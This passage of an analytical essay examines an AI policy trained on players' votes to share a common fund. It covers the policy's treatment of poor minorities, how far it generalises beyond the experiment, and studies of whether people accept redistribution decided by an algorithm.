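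Unlike those respondents, the players in the allocation game had something to gain. A tail player may accept that the head player earned his coins and still vote for the rule that pays tail players more. In a study of redistribution in the US, Italy, Germany and Norway, Grimalda and Farina found that people who earned, or expected to earn, less than the median behaved as libertarians more often in the US and Italy than in Germany and Norway, while people above the median behaved similarly everywhere. Tail players have three of the four votes, so a different policy could win in each country even if head players behaved the same in all of them.

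Outside the game, people who think the rich became rich through selfishness see inequality as unfair and support redistribution more strongly, as Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis*. In the game, the head player became rich through a random draw, so voters had no behaviour to judge. Letting players earn their endowments before the game would show whether such judgments change the votes.

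### When the minority is poor

Majority rule gives everyone an equal say, but it lets a majority benefit itself at a minority's expense, which critics call the tyranny of the majority. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority. They argue that the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. They also suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, as laws often do.

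The reply is fair for their game, but it leaves out that the minority was protected by its wealth. The head player had only one vote in four, but he had most of the coins, or close to it, in the unequal groups where the conflict was sharpest. A policy that neglected him lost votes because the tail players needed his coins.

Now suppose the endowments are (10, 10, 10, 2), so that the minority is one poor player. If everyone contributes everything, the fund is 51.2 coins. Without the poor player's 2 coins, it would still be 48, so he has almost nothing to bargain with. The liberal egalitarian rule gives all four players 12.8 coins each. The libertarian rule gives each rich player 16 and the poor player 3.2. If each player votes for the rule that gives him more, the libertarian rule wins by 3 votes to 1, and the poor player gets three quarters less than he would under the liberal egalitarian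 rule.

A player with no coins would be even worse off. The libertarian rule would pay him nothing, and the liberal egalitarian formula would be undefined, because his relative contribution would be zero divided by zero. The experiments did not test this case, since every player had at least 2 coins, but many real allocation policies exist mainly for people who cannot contribute.

The virtual players' voting formula gives a rough estimate of how many votes a policy would lose by protecting the poor player. The table compares several policies with the libertarian rule over ten rounds, assuming that everyone contributes everything and that the three rich players split equally whatever the poor player doesn't get.

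| Poor player's payout per round | Each rich player's payout | Expected votes out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (libertarian) | 16.0 | 2.00 |
| 3.6 | 15.9 | 2.30 |
| 6.4 | 14.9 | 1.55 |
| 12.8 (equal shares) | 12.8 | 1.03 |

The vote-maximising policy pays the poor player about 3.6 coins. This is enough to make his vote nearly certain, and paying him more would only lose votes among the rich. A rule that he must get at least 6.4 coins loses 0.75 of a vote and turns a winning policy into a losing one. Any protection that changes what the policy does will lose some votes, because the policy already maximises them.

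In their preprint, Koster and colleagues mention both hard and soft constraints, without arguing for or against either. A hard constraint would rule out any payout below 6.4. A soft one would subtract a penalty from the expected votes J, where y is the poor player's payout and λ is the price of each missing coin:

$$J - \lambda\,\max(0,\;6.4 - y)$$

In this example, if λ is 0.2 votes per coin, the best policy still pays the poor player less than 4 coins. If λ is 0.3, it pays him the full 6.4. Whoever sets λ therefore decides most of the poor player's income, and a seemingly minor change in λ can greatly affect it.

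Letting the players vote on the constraint doesn't help, since each coin it guarantees to the poor player costs every rich player a third of a coin. They could instead vote before learning their endowments. If everyone contributes everything, a player with an equal chance of each position would receive 12.8 coins on average however the policy divides the fund, so anyone who dislikes risk would want a high minimum. This is a small version of John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Such a vote is easy to arrange in an experiment but hard among people who already know what they own.

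Otherwise, the designer, a legislature or a court sets the constraint. Koster and colleagues present votes as a way to spare AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective. With a protected minimum, someone other than the voters must make part of that choice. That isn't a reason to leave the minimum out, but it means the votes alone cannot justify the resulting policy.

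### Outside the game

Players in the allocation game can keep their coins, but they can't take them to another group. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), a head player gets 8.8 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule if everyone contributes fully. In a group of four head players, he would get 16. If he could move, he probably would, and the three players he left behind would get 6.4 each instead of 8.8. A tax authority has to consider this kind of exit, but the policy was trained on votes from a game that didn't allow it.

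The game also differs from real politics in that nobody campaigns, spreads false claims about a policy or lobbies its designers, and the stakes are a few pounds. Whether these differences matter is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from research on a related subject.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when players can pay to punish one another. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat, across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of endowments. Its effect on earnings, after subtracting the cost of punishment, depended on the setting. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody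 does, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Both results come from a second wave of experiments, in which the researchers repeated each game 8 to 12 times.

Whether players could chat was the best predictor of the effect of punishment. It also changed how much other features mattered, including how much a longer game improved that effect. A researcher who tested only one setting could have concluded either that punishment helps groups or that it harms them.

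The range may be narrower for an allocation policy, which can penalise low contributors without destroying any coins. But Koster and colleagues tested their policy with only one group size, one growth factor and one length of game. The policy's share of the vote varied widely in their main test, even though they changed only the rival policy and the tail players' endowments. Their results are therefore a narrow basis for predicting votes on a real tax or bonus scheme.

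### A method for making proposals

Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government", in which automated agents make policy without human intervention. They distinguish developing a policy from implementing it, which they leave to elected representatives. In their preprint, human policymakers are the final judges of whether a new mechanism is safe, viable, fair and effective. Tacchetti and colleagues agree that mechanisms designed by AI are not ready for real use, especially in sensitive areas such as the redistribution of wealth.

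This position relies much less on the four premises. A proposal need not come from a representative sample or work in every setting, because someone will examine it before it binds anyone. A policy that beats several familiar rules in votes by real players is worth examining. But the people who examine it must then provide most of the justification, and they may be tempted to treat the winning vote as decisive.

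### Explanation, deliberation and appeal

People who decide on a policy need to understand it. The vote-trained policy is simple enough to put into words, but Koster and colleagues warn that some other AI-designed mechanisms may not be. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between a network's power and how well people can interpret it.

Players in the experiment never read a description of the policy. They judged it by its payouts, from which they could learn how it affected them but not how it would affect other people. Someone who reads that the policy pays almost nothing to people who give less than about half their coins can ask what would happen to a person whose medical bills leave too little to give. Players would not think to ask that after ten rounds, because they could all afford to give everything. In the game with the shared pool, players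 preferred the rule that was explained more fully, although that rule differed in other ways too.

Deliberation before a vote lets people raise such questions. Koster and colleagues gave players up to four minutes to vote, with no discussion. Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes "a limited version of democracy" because it overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They suggest choosing participants by lot, so that the group resembles the population, and hope that language models will help people reach agreement through discussion. In the group with one poor player, discussion would at least let him give reasons to the three people who can outvote him, though they could still ignore him.

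A person also needs a way to contest a decision after the vote. Suppose a player means to give 10 coins and types 1 by mistake. The policy treats him as a free rider and pays him almost nothing. Because it has no memory and applies the same standard to everyone, it cannot make an exception for his mistake. A human official could, but would need a record of the round and the power to change the payout. Since the policy has already paid out the whole fund, any correction would have to take coins back from the other players or come from a reserve, which the rules of the game don't allow.

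### Whether people accept an algorithm

People's views of a procedure affect whether it works. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research by Tyler showing that people who see a procedure as fair are more likely to regard government action as legitimate and to comply with the law. Koster and colleagues' players did not know that they were judging an algorithm, so other studies are needed to show whether people would knowingly accept one.

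Chugunova and Luhan tested this with 212 people, 98 per cent of them students, recruited through a laboratory in Hamburg. Twenty served as human decision makers. The other 192 earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. In each of six rounds they had a new partner, saw what both had earned, and chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If the partners disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random.

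Participants chose the algorithm 63.6 per cent of the time. The published test treats all 1,152 choices as independent even though each person made six, but the result would still be well beyond chance if each person counted only once. The researchers expected people to choose the algorithm because it could not discriminate. To test this, they told some participants which of two paintings the decision maker and both partners preferred, a trivial difference that can still lead people to favour their own side. Participants chose the algorithm at almost the same rate with this information (63.9 per cent) as without it (63.3 per cent). People who had earned more than their partner from effort or talent were more likely to choose a human.

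This algorithm was a simple allocation policy based on human feedback. It drew its decisions from the survey of 506 people, so if 76 per cent of them had left a given gap alone, the algorithm left it alone with 76 per cent probability. The human alternative was one stranger whose only instruction was to be fair. Participants may therefore have preferred several hundred people's judgement to one person's, whether or not a machine applied it.

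They were less enthusiastic about the results, rating human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale for both fairness and satisfaction. The fairness difference is only marginally significant in one of the main models and disappears in a simpler analysis. In their 2022 working paper, Chugunova and Luhan had reported that participants found the two equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions.

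Inconsistency had a much larger effect. Participants did not mark a decision down for following a different principle from their own, but they rated it 1.38 points less fair if it followed no recognisable principle. Such decisions made up 13 per cent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 per cent of the human ones. The algorithm made a separate draw for each kind of token, so it could split what one player had earned by effort and leave another's lucky winnings alone. Survey respondents had supported each part of such a decision, but few people would defend the combination. Any policy that combines people's preferences one issue at a time risks the same inconsistency.

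Knowing that an algorithm is in charge can also change how people work, and therefore how much there is to divide. Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment by Bai and others in an Alibaba warehouse, where a computer terminal gave some workers their lists of items to collect and a manager gave others theirs. The workers who used the terminal thought the lists were fairer and worked almost 20 per cent more efficiently. In a study by Strobel, by contrast, people put in less effort when an automatic system set the performance they needed for a bonus, apparently because they expected the system to demand less.

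Acceptance also depends on who would otherwise decide. *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) studied American support for handing government decisions to AI, using the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as its case. When the experiment led people to see the chair as a supporter of the opposing party, their support for delegating to AI rose by more than 45 per cent. Some of that support probably reflects opposition to the chair and could disappear when someone from their own party takes over.
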